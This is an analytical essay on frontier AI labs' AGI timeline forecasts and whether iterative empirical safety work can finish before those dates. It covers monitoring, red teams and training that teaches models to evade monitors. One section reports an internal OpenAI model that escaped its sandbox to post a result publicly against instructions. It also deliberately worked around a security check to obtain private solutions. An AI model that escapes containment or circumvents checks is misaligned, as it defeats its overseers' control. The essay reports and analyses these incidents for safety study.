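# Short AGI timelines and gradual empirical safety work at frontier AI labs

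## The forecasts, the safety strategy and where they conflict

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and their leaders have forecast that AI will come close to, match or exceed human experts sometime between 2026 and 2029. The same companies say they will make such AI safe largely by building a model, watching what it does wrong, correcting that, and applying the lesson to the next model. The forecasts leave little time for this process. How serious the conflict is depends on how many of these cycles a lab needs and how many it can complete before the forecast dates.

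### The basic terms

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. These models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training sets those numbers in stages. During *pretraining*, which is long and expensive, the network predicts the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing and computer code, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly after each guess. A new large pretraining run marks a new model generation, but many releases with a new version number are upgrades of an existing generation.

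*Reinforcement learning* comes next. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A model can learn to write working software this way, but it can also learn to trick the scoring program, which is one of the more common failures.

*Alignment* means that a model pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. The word also refers to research on how to achieve this. An *evaluation* is a test, run by a lab or an outside body, of a model's capability, such as whether it can break into a server, or its conduct, such as whether it lies about having finished a task. Nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims by examining the numbers inside it, so labs rely heavily on evaluations and on monitoring models in use.

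*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The leaders of the three labs have each made this definition stricter or used another term, so they are forecasting different things. *Recursive self-improvement*, which matters for all of their forecasts, is the use of AI models to build more capable successors. It is "full" when no human takes part.

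### Who forecast what

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defined it as a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" that has every tool available to a person working at a computer and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei gave an earliest date for powerful AI, said it could take much longer, and then set timing aside to discuss what happens after it arrives.

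In March 2025, five months after Amodei's essay, Anthropic made a firmer forecast when it answered a request from the White House science office for advice on an AI action plan. In the submission, Anthropic (2025) kept the word "could" and extended the range to the end of 2027, but also stated flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. On the web page announcing the submission, Anthropic used the word "will" and a range ending in early 2027. This is the firmest of Anthropic's dates, and the company attributed it to Amodei's essay, which was less definite. The definition of powerful AI had also loosened slightly, since "matching or exceeding" a Nobel Prize winner was now enough and the millions of fast copies were no longer included.

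In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei returned to the question and saw "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few. One reason was the "scaling laws", the pattern of models getting predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. The other was that AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next model. From this second reason he drew a separate and arguably more important forecast about when a generation of AI might build its successor on its own. In a footnote, he distinguished the technology's arrival from its social effects, many of which he expected to lag by a few years. That lag is somewhat reassuring about jobs but less so about safety, since a misaligned model could do harm inside the lab that trained it before the wider economy adopts it.

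By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had made the forecast conditional on the scaling laws holding for another year or two. Over the twenty months that the three essays span, the earliest date moved from 2026 to early 2027 to the middle of 2027, so it stayed about one to two years away. A sceptic will recognise this pattern from forecasts of fusion power. But the wording grew stronger over the same period, from "could" in 2024 to "likely" in 2026, and a forecaster who was merely postponing the date would have had no reason to strengthen it.

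OpenAI's leaders have mostly declined to date AGI. On 28 October 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, took a question about its arrival during a livestream. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman's reply that the term had become "hugely overloaded". He instead offered a target of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, preceded by a less capable "AI research intern" by September 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described the later system as fully autonomous and able to run independent research projects. A company can set such goals without believing it will probably meet them, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes Altman as saying "We may totally fail at this goal". OpenAI's *AI progress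 and recommendations* is closer to a forecast, though of results, with AI making very small scientific discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.

OpenAI has since kept the March 2028 date but changed the target. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote only of AI systems doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research, "in tandem" with the staff. The Decoder, in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, read this as a retreat from full automation by 2028. That seems only partly right, because the same post still lists an automated AI researcher as the first of the company's three main goals. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) restated the date, now for a researcher that works "under human supervision". A system that does a good share of the research alongside people is much easier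 to build than one that runs projects alone, so OpenAI could have the first in March 2028 and still be years from the second.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, does use the term AGI, by which he means the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His forecast was the longest of the three and has shortened the fastest. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traces it from five to ten years in December 2025, through about 2030 in May 2026, to two or three years in an interview with WSJ Magazine in October 2026. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) warns that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so the exact path is uncertain, though its direction is not. There are two reasons not to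 rely too heavily on the new date. Hassabis acknowledged, according to Tom's Guide, that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. And as recently as April he had listed memory, reliable reasoning and learning from new experience as unsolved problems.

| Date | Who | Wording | What the date is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei | "could come as early as 2026" | Powerful AI, earliest date |
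| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Powerful AI, earliest date |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, website | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Powerful AI, expected date |
| October 2025 | Altman, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | "automated AI research intern", by September 2026 | A company goal |
| October 2025 | Altman, in TechRadar | "Our goal is by March 2028 to have a true automated AI researcher" | A company goal |
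| Late 2025 | OpenAI | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | Scientific results |
| January 2026 | Amodei | "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | Powerful AI, earliest date |
| January 2026 | Amodei | "may be only 1–2 years away" | AI that builds the next generation on its own |
| June 2026 | Amodei | "If these scaling laws continue for only a year or two longer", then "likely" | Powerful AI, on a condition |
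| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | "by March of 2028 we may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI | AI research jointly with people |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028" | A company goal, under human supervision |
| October 2026 | Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | "It's soon"; two to three years (the outlet's paraphrase) | AGI, full human range |

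The automated AI researcher is the narrowest item in the table, since it need not write good novels or derive general relativity, but it may matter most for safety. If it works, it will speed up work on every other item, and Altman and Pachocki expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

### How the earliest forecasts stand in December 2026

Powerful AI in Amodei's sense does not seem to have arrived, but one part of his definition, proving unsolved mathematical theorems, may have been met. On 26 November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof, written in the computer-checkable language Lean,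 from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This account comes from a newsletter, not a referee. If the proof stands, it decisively meets that part of the definition and makes OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" for 2026 look too cautious.

The definition also included writing extremely good novels. The same issue of the newsletter has a heading on AI writing, with the comment that AIs "remain remarkably bad at it".

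OpenAI's research agents are still some way from working alone for days or weeks, although OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its research-intern goal on time. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The goal is met by that definition, but OpenAI both wrote the definition and took the measurements. To its credit, it also published unfavorable results. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. OpenAI also cautioned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than its figures for code and experiments might suggest.

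Recursive self-improvement offers another check. A model that outdid Nobel laureates at programming and engineering and could work unaided for weeks should be able to do most of an AI researcher's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says of AI that designs its own successor, "We are not there yet." On 30 November, Amodei still held that today's AI could not do this without people but might in the near future, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly account of his latest essay. Newer models do not settle the matter. In early December, Zvi judged in *AI #197* that OpenAI's latest, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent than before but less useful in many respects.

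None of this refutes the forecast "could come as early as 2026". It gives an earliest date without a probability, so only arrival before that date could have proved it wrong. The website version uses "will", so it will be wrong if what it predicts hasn't happened by early 2027.

Early in 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would be writing up to 90 per cent of software code within six to nine months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found this largely true at Anthropic but wrong for code overall, with the share at most other businesses at about 20 to 40 per cent. As in the footnote on social effects, the capability seems to have arrived on time and adoption late. This suggests that his dates are better read as dates for what happens inside a frontier lab, which is where the safety question first comes up. Kahn's article also shows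 how forecasts can lose their hedges when they are reported. He described the January essay as predicting that AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years, but Amodei had written only that there was a decent chance of this.

### Forecasts from outside the labs

Opinion varies much more outside the labs. Amodei acknowledged in 2024 that many people doubt powerful AI will come soon, and that some doubt it will ever come. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. In its earlier exercises, both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. This is some reason to doubt forecasts that put powerful AI far in the future, though a model can do well on a benchmark and still be poor at the job the benchmark imitates.

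The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, is at the early end of the range of forecasts. *AI 2027* is an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The group's forecasts rely on the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete. In mid-November, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but added, "We also might not."

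Opinion on when AGI will arrive ranges from within a year to never, so a safety plan cannot treat the lab leaders' dates as a consensus. Still, a company that tells governments it may have such a system by 2028 needs a safety plan that works by 2028, whether or not the date turns out to be right.

### The safety strategy and the argument against it

In gradual empirical safety work, a frontier lab trains a model, observes how it fails in tests and in use, corrects the failures, and checks the corrections on a later model. The lab repeats this as models become more capable, and expects to have learned how to make them safe by the time an unsafe one would be catastrophic.

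OpenAI described its gradual, empirical approach to safety at length in a 2025 safety statement and has kept to it since. In September 2026 it wrote that alignment work "starts with measuring and mitigating the safety problems we see today". Engineers have made most technologies safe this way, and it has a great advantage over working from theory because real failures reveal problems that people didn't expect.

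Gradual empirical safety work also depends on someone surviving each failure and remaining in control, so that they can learn from it. Call the level at which a serious alignment failure could do irreversible damage *critical capability*. Labs can learn from failures below that level, but the first bad failure above it may leave nobody able to learn from it, so a lab has to finish whatever learning requires trial and error before its systems reach that point.

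Now let T be the time left until critical capability, and let c be the time that one *learning round* takes: observe a model, find a failure, correct it, and check the correction on a later model. If each round builds on the one before, the number of full rounds that fit is at most

T / c, rounded down.

Suppose, for illustration, that critical capability arrives on OpenAI's target date of March 2028, about fifteen months from December 2026. That leaves time for two six-month rounds or five three-month rounds. If critical capability were twenty-five years away, there would be time for fifty six-month rounds, and hardly anyone would call the strategy rushed. Most of the disagreement about whether the strategy is reckless is about T, the time until critical capability.

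Let N be the number of rounds a lab needs. The strategy finishes in time only if N × c is no greater than T. Nobody knows T, so the useful quantity is the probability that T is smaller than N × c, meaning that time runs out before the lab has learned what it needs to. The problem therefore remains even though the forecasts are hedged with "could". For example, a lab that needs four rounds of six months needs two years. If its chief executive sees a decent chance of critical capability within two years, he sees a decent chance of running out of time, even if his best guess is five years.

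Rounds can run in parallel, since several labs work at once and one lab can study many failures in the same month. Labs learn more from each model this way, but it does not increase the number of rounds that can happen in sequence. A lab can check a correction on a later model only once that model exists, and it cannot study that model's failures beforehand. Amodei makes the general point in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he lists the speed of the outside world among the limits on even a very intelligent system. He notes that science often needs experiments in sequence, "each learning from or building on the last", so a project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. He also thinks that many, perhaps most, discoveries in biology are independent and can proceed in parallel. How far alignment resembles biology in that respect is an important open question.

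### Why it is not a contradiction

The short forecasts and the gradual strategy are logically consistent. They conflict only under the further assumptions that N is large, that c cannot shrink much, that critical capability comes no later than the forecast systems, and that nobody will wait. If any one of these is false, there may be enough time for the gradual strategy.

N may be small if models are already fairly well aligned and need only two or three more corrections, and c may fall if AI does much of the safety research. The forecast systems may also arrive without being dangerous enough for a failure to be irreversible, which might be true of an automated researcher working under close supervision. Or the labs may deliberately lengthen T. Amodei has called for this in two essays on pacing, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*,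 reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed a training run.

Each way of resolving the conflict is an empirical claim that needs evidence. A lab can consistently forecast powerful AI in two years and plan to learn to make it safe by iterating, but its position is incomplete until it says how many iterations it needs, how long each one takes, and what happens if they do not fit into two years.

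Critics tend to fill in the missing numbers pessimistically. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) counts model generations instead of months. He assumes six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off, which he calls optimistic. Anthropic has offered to wait 14 days after each frontier model, so six waits would add 84 days to T. The figure of six is a guess, and twenty would be no easier to refute. But counting generations, unlike counting months, shows that a lab can produce many new models and learn very little if AI shortens the time between generations faster than it shortens a learning round.

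### Continuous progress can still be fast

A common defence of gradual learning is that if capability rises smoothly, each model will differ little from its predecessor, and dangerous behaviour will appear first in weak and harmless forms that give the lab warning. This argument has considerable merit, but it treats two properties as one when one can be present without the other.

Progress is *continuous* when capability rises without large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go in. Progress is *slow* when capability rises gently relative to the calendar. Write capability as a function of effort, and effort as a function of time. The speed that a safety team experiences is then a product:

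capability gained per month = capability gained per unit of effort × effort added per month.

Continuity is a statement about the first factor. It puts no limit on the second.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each doubling of effort adds exactly one step of capability and that a learning round takes six months. If effort doubles once a year, capability rises half a step during a round, and the lab tests its correction on a model much like the one it studied. If effort doubles every two months, capability rises three steps in the same time, so by the time the lab understands a failure, its current model is three steps beyond the one it studied. The curve of capability against effort is identical in both cases. Progress can also be slow on average but discontinuous, as when a field stands still for a decade and then leaps.

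In January 2026 Amodei described "a smooth, unyielding increase" in what models can do and, on the same page, argued that AI which builds its own successors may be only a year or two away. The two claims are compatible. He uses the smooth trend as evidence for the short timeline, because a smooth trend can be extrapolated.

Recursive self-improvement acts on the second factor. Once models do part of the research, effort depends on capability, and each gain in capability makes effort grow faster. For example, before June 2026, OpenAI's coding agents together ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, OpenAI calculated, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every one worked by a human. An agent's hour is worth less than a researcher's, and a shortage of computing power may limit the total. Still, agent hours can grow this quickly without a jump in what any single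 model can do.

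## How a lab learns from one model to make the next one safer

A learning round has to keep up with this kind of growth. Labs have no common procedure for these rounds, but their documents describe roughly the same sequence. A lab tests a model before anyone uses it, releases it to a few people, monitors what it does, finds a failure, corrects it, writes new tests, widens access, and applies the lesson to the next model. An early error tends to undermine the later stages, because a lab can't correct a failure it hasn't noticed.

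### From the first tests to a discovered failure

Before release, a lab needs a list of dangers and a set of tasks that stand in for them, because nobody can safely test whether a model would attack a power grid. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's strategy and describes what such tests can establish. At best they show inability, meaning that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Otherwise, the lab can show that its safeguards hold against a *red team*, a group that attacks the lab's own systems. The red team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in far more effort. Inability is a much stronger argument because it does not depend on the model's aims, but Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that it might soon stop applying.

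The simplest way for a test to fail is to leave something out. Testing a model on twenty-minute tasks, for example, reveals little about what it does on the third day of a long one. Tests can also mislead. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) raises the possibility that a model passes even very hard tests because it is pretending to be aligned. Anthropic thought it would be nearly impossible to distinguish such a model from an aligned one by its behaviour, but "merely very difficult" to do so by studying the computations inside the network.

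A limited release tests the model on real work, which is messier than the tasks testers invent. The lab has to keep the group of users small and be able to withdraw the model. Zvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that a lab can responsibly take more chances with a "closed" release than with an "open" one, because it has better options if something goes wrong. But restricting who uses a model does not restrict what it can reach, so the lab also needs a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that the model cannot escape.

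Monitoring requires a record of the model's actions and somebody to read it. A heavily used model produces more than people can read, so Shah and colleagues propose that an AI monitor that is cheap to run check everything and pass the doubtful cases to a more capable one that costs more. An AI monitor may itself be misaligned and withhold what it finds. Monitoring also fails if the lab has not switched it on. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models involved as running with reduced safeguards.

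An alert helps a lab discover a problem only if someone understands the alert and has the authority to act on it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a team had noticed the problem in late May, and a further alert on 27 June did not stop the evaluation.

### From correction to the next model

A lab can correct a failure by retraining the model so that it no longer tends to behave that way, or by putting barriers around it so that the same behaviour does less damage. Barriers are usually quicker, and the lab can build them without understanding the cause of the failure.

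If a lab retrains a model by penalising whatever its monitor flags, the model can avoid the penalty either by dropping the bad action or by carrying it out in a way the monitor misses. Training rewards both equally, so Shah and colleagues suggest that a lab may want to keep its monitor out of training. Otherwise, the number of recorded failures can fall while the behaviour continues, and the lab can wrongly believe it has learned how to prevent it.

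After an incident with one model, a lab can write a test based on it and run that test on every later model. Writing the test takes some imagination, because one that copies the incident too closely will catch only a repeat of it. Tests also become less informative as developers train against them, because a good score eventually shows mostly that the model has learned the test.

Before a lab widens access to a model, someone has to judge that the remaining failures are tolerable. Wider access then gives the lab many more observers. Shah and colleagues point out that if a company overlooks a capability in its own model, its users will probably find it. Some users may be harmed in the process. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of AI risks, objects that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before the lab has fully dealt with it (quoted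 in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

Finally, the lab has to apply the lesson to the next model. Tests and monitors sit outside the model, so a lab can reuse them at once. It has to repeat the retraining, because a new model generation does not inherit the old adjustments. How well either works on the new model depends largely on how similar the two models are. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's models differ so little. AI Brief (2026), a news digest, reports that OpenAI used past conversations to forecast how new models would behave and was typically off by a factor of 1.5. If that is right, it is some evidence that behaviour is predictable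 from one model to the next. The lab cannot be sure that a repair works beyond the first model until a later model passes the new tests.

### One round in practice: OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives a fairly candid account of most of a round of learning from a model. OpenAI designed the model, which was internal, to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry about how many pairs of points in a set of a given size can be exactly one unit apart.

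OpenAI's existing tests had not captured what the model did once staff began using it. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been instructed to report the result only on the company's Slack, but the contest's rules were to post results publicly. The model followed the contest's rules, and after about an hour of trying, it got out of its sandbox to post the result.

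The harm was negligible, and the contest arguably gained from it. OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. Even if a lab cuts off a model's access immediately, it can't take back what the model has already published.

The other main incident is harder to attribute to conflicting instructions. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to obtain them. When a security check stopped it, it deliberately worked around the check. Each step could look acceptable on its own, and only the sequence of actions showed its aim. The model was entirely open about what it was doing in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, which must have made it much easier for OpenAI to understand the incident and learn from it.

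OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the incidents, and retrained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. During this work, it found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. This useful finding would have been unlikely to come from theory. Forgetting accounts for only some of the unwanted behavior, since a model that describes how it is evading a check still remembers the check.

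OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the whole course of the model's work. It can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether it was a false alarm.

To check the repair, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, though OpenAI gives no figure, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it failed only because it timed out. "Low severity" seems fair for one machine in a research cluster, but it would not be for a model with wider permissions. The replay also tested the safeguards only against failures OpenAI already knew about.

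OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention since. Its account contains very few dates.

| Stage | What OpenAI did | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Relied on existing tests, which missed the failures | Not given |
| Limited release | Let staff use the model under monitoring | Start not given; maths result announced about two months before the report |
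| Discovery | Identified several unwanted behaviours | Not given |
| Pause | Stopped internal access | Start and length not given |
| Correction and new tests | Retrained the model, built tests and a monitor | Not given |
| Check | Replayed known failures with the new safeguards | Not given |
| Renewed access | Restored limited internal use | "Several weeks" before 20 July |
| Wider release and transfer | Neither reported | None |

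The dates allow only a rough estimate of how long the repair took. If the pause came after the mathematical announcement, and "several weeks" means at least three, then OpenAI renewed access at most about six weeks after the pause. If the pause came earlier, the repair may have taken longer. Either way, that time covers only the repair of one model. OpenAI had not yet released the model to the public or shown that the corrections worked on a successor, so the round was still incomplete by the stricter definition.

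### Why the labs chose to learn this way

In March 2023, Anthropic argued that researchers make little progress without close contact with what they study, and that theorizing without experiments leads them to worry about the wrong problems. For example, AI researchers long assumed on theoretical grounds that training would get stuck in *local minima*, settings that no small change can improve even though much better ones exist. That worry proved largely unfounded, while few people foresaw *adversarial examples*, slightly altered inputs that completely fool a network.

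Anthropic also argued that this research requires the most capable models, because the problems that worried it most might appear only in systems near human level, and some of its safety methods worked only on large models. It recognized that building frontier models to study them may speed up the technology it is worried about. It planned to deliberately train dangerous tendencies into small, weak models as well, so that it could study these failures without waiting for a powerful model to produce them.

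Two details of the 2023 document matter more now than they did then. The first is Anthropic's estimate of a greater than 10 per cent chance of broadly human-level AI within the next decade. That is a lower bound, but it is far from Amodei's later "1–2 years", and learning by iteration looks much easier to rely on with ten years available. The second is Anthropic's division of the future into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, according to how hard safety turns out to be. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. If so, a long run of successful learning rounds would be weak evidence that the next one will succeed. Anthropic concluded that it should assume it might be in a bad scenario until it had good evidence otherwise.

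In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI bases its approach on a change in how it expects AGI to arrive. The company used to expect a discontinuous moment when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, a lab could only practice for the moment by treating weak models with more caution than they warrant. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system". It therefore sees deployment, which it had mostly considered a risk, as helpful to safety. It also argues that releasing models gives society time to adapt and spreads the benefits.

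The two companies' arguments are in tension. Anthropic wanted frontier models partly because it believed large models differ in kind from small ones, with "sudden, unpredictable changes" as they grow. OpenAI is confident in learning from its current model because it expects the next one to be only a modest step beyond it. If Anthropic's premise is right, a lab has more need to study each new model because it can rely less on what it learned from the previous one.

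Google DeepMind's document puts much tighter limits on learning by release. Shah and colleagues call this approach "observe and mitigate" and recommend it for most risks. They consider it obviously insufficient for *severe harm*, meaning an incident bad enough to significantly harm humanity. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation because an experiment could have caused the disaster.

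AI developers can't do a comparable calculation. Shah and colleagues therefore face what they call an evidence dilemma. Precautions taken early rest on thin evidence and may prove useless or counterproductive, but waiting for conclusive evidence is also unacceptable. They compromise by working now on dangers that follow from foreseeable capabilities and deferring the more speculative ones. Deferring a danger is safe only if developers can see it well before it arrives, so this approach requires an assumption about how AI progresses.

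### Approximate continuity and the "anytime" approach

Shah and colleagues assume *approximate continuity*, meaning that general capabilities should rise without large jumps relative to computing power, research effort and data. They do not assume that capabilities will rise this way over calendar time. In its statement, OpenAI argues from steady progress to the value of learning from each model without drawing this distinction, which weakens its argument.

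Shah and colleagues accept some surprises, provided that no model goes in one step from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Surprises must also be rare enough for a lab to handle at reasonable expense. Each should affect a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses will probably still keep it from completing dangerous real-world tasks.

The evidence that models improve gradually as computing power grows is decent for broad measures and weaker for individual skills. Shah and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues, who predicted models' average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point using a twentieth of the computing power. Owen extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computing power and predicted scores on broad benchmarks with errors of up to 20 points. Models sometimes improve abruptly on individual tasks. Shah and colleagues found only a few published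 cases of a model going from chance-level scores to more than 90 per cent, and the two they describe each involved a roughly tenfold or greater increase in computing power.

A 20-point error can be the difference between a model that usually fails and one that usually succeeds. These studies measured what models can do, but applying a safety lesson from one model to the next also depends on whether their behavior changes smoothly, and smooth gains in test scores don't show that it does.

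Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems doing research will set off a runaway feedback loop, which is a further difficulty because it would leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react". They propose having AI take on more of the safety work too, so that the effort spent preparing for each advance grows along with the effort spent producing it. The continuity assumption does not guarantee this, because it would hold just as well if a lab put all the extra effort into capability.

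For short timelines, Shah and colleagues propose an *anytime* approach, meaning one that a lab could put in place quickly whenever it became necessary. They chose it because they are highly uncertain about dates but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. Powerful AI here means a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The approach favours measures that fit into the way labs already train and run models, such as monitoring and access limits. Other methods might give firmer guarantees, but nobody knows whether they will be ready. Shah and colleagues still want someone to pursue slower research, such as using mathematical proof to verify AI systems, but leave it outside their plan.

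This seems a sensible way to prepare for a date nobody knows, and it makes a lab less dependent on finishing a set number of rounds. However, "anytime" refers only to when a lab could introduce the measures, not to whether they would be enough. Shah and colleagues describe the whole plan as a roadmap with many open research problems.

### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the company's 2025 statement but objected strongly to its passage on GPT-2. OpenAI had announced this language model in February 2019 and at first declined to release it in full, for fear of misuse. The statement attributed that decision to OpenAI's old view that progress would be discontinuous. Brundage, who had taken part in the decision, replied that none of it was based on that view. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each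 step, which in his opinion was already iterative deployment.

Brundage's larger worry, Nolan reports, was that the retelling set up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". Without that evidence, the company would keep shipping. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Much of the rest of OpenAI's statement counts against the charge that it demands overwhelming evidence of danger. OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it tries to develop safeguards even for behaviour nobody has yet seen in the real world. It warned against assuming "alignment by default" and called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". It also said that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release, in which case it might restrict them to trusted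 users or release only their outputs.

Caution on thin evidence also has a poor record. GPT-2 is one example, since little of the feared misuse happened. Looking back on the episode, Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, saw "a big problem" in using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present (quoted in Willison, 2024). He was writing about government regulation, where a mistaken rule is hard to repeal, but a lab that holds back a harmless model also loses the chance to learn from its users.

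This reply rebuts the charge that OpenAI acts only on proof of harm, but it does not answer Brundage's point about GPT-2 itself. Zvi, who accepts iterative deployment "at the current margins" with proper precautions, argues that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. Nobody knew what the model would do in the world, so the harmless result does not show that the caution was a mistake. A staged release let OpenAI find out while it could still switch the model off.

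The two possible errors also differ in how much harm they do, and the difference grows with capability. Holding back GPT-2 for some months did little harm, and releasing it at once would probably have done little too. Near critical capability, an unnecessary delay still wastes months, but an unjustified release may do damage that nobody can undo. The burden of proof should therefore change as models get stronger, and at some point the lab should have to show that going ahead is safe. Zvi supports releasing models in steps only if the lab also uses the releases to learn when it should stop. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI names no such point and leaves the criteria for release to its Preparedness Framework, a separate set of company rules.

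## How many learning rounds fit before the forecast dates

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The end of March 2028 is almost 16 months after 4 December 2026. If OpenAI keeps up the pace of the past year, it will release about eight more models in that time but start only one new numbered series, and it might complete four learning rounds. The schedule therefore looks much more comfortable when measured in releases than in numbered series.

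### Releases, generations and completed rounds

Releases are the easiest to count. Eight followed GPT-5 in about 15 months, or roughly one every two months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, dates GPT-5 to August 2025. Versions 5.1 to 5.6 came next. The first five appear on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where the non-profit METR publishes its tests of AI models. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) is dated 26 June. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) dates GPT-6 Astra to September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra to 18 November.

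Anthropic has released its Opus models more slowly. METR had tested Claude Opus 4.1 by 6 August 2025 and published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) on 22 September 2026. At least three other Opus models came out between those dates, so the average interval between releases was at most about three and a half months.

Generations are harder to count because version numbers are a poor guide to changes in pretraining. GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after GPT-5, and at that pace one more such step fits before the end of March 2028, with three months to spare. But Zvi points out that OpenAI's measure of pretraining barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. The large improvement therefore began partway through the GPT-5 series, so 13 months is only a convenient proxy for the length of a generation.

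A count of public releases leaves out the models that labs train but don't release, including some of the most capable. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models in July, August–September and September–October 2026, roughly five or six weeks apart. Its staff already use the most capable of its internal models in their research.

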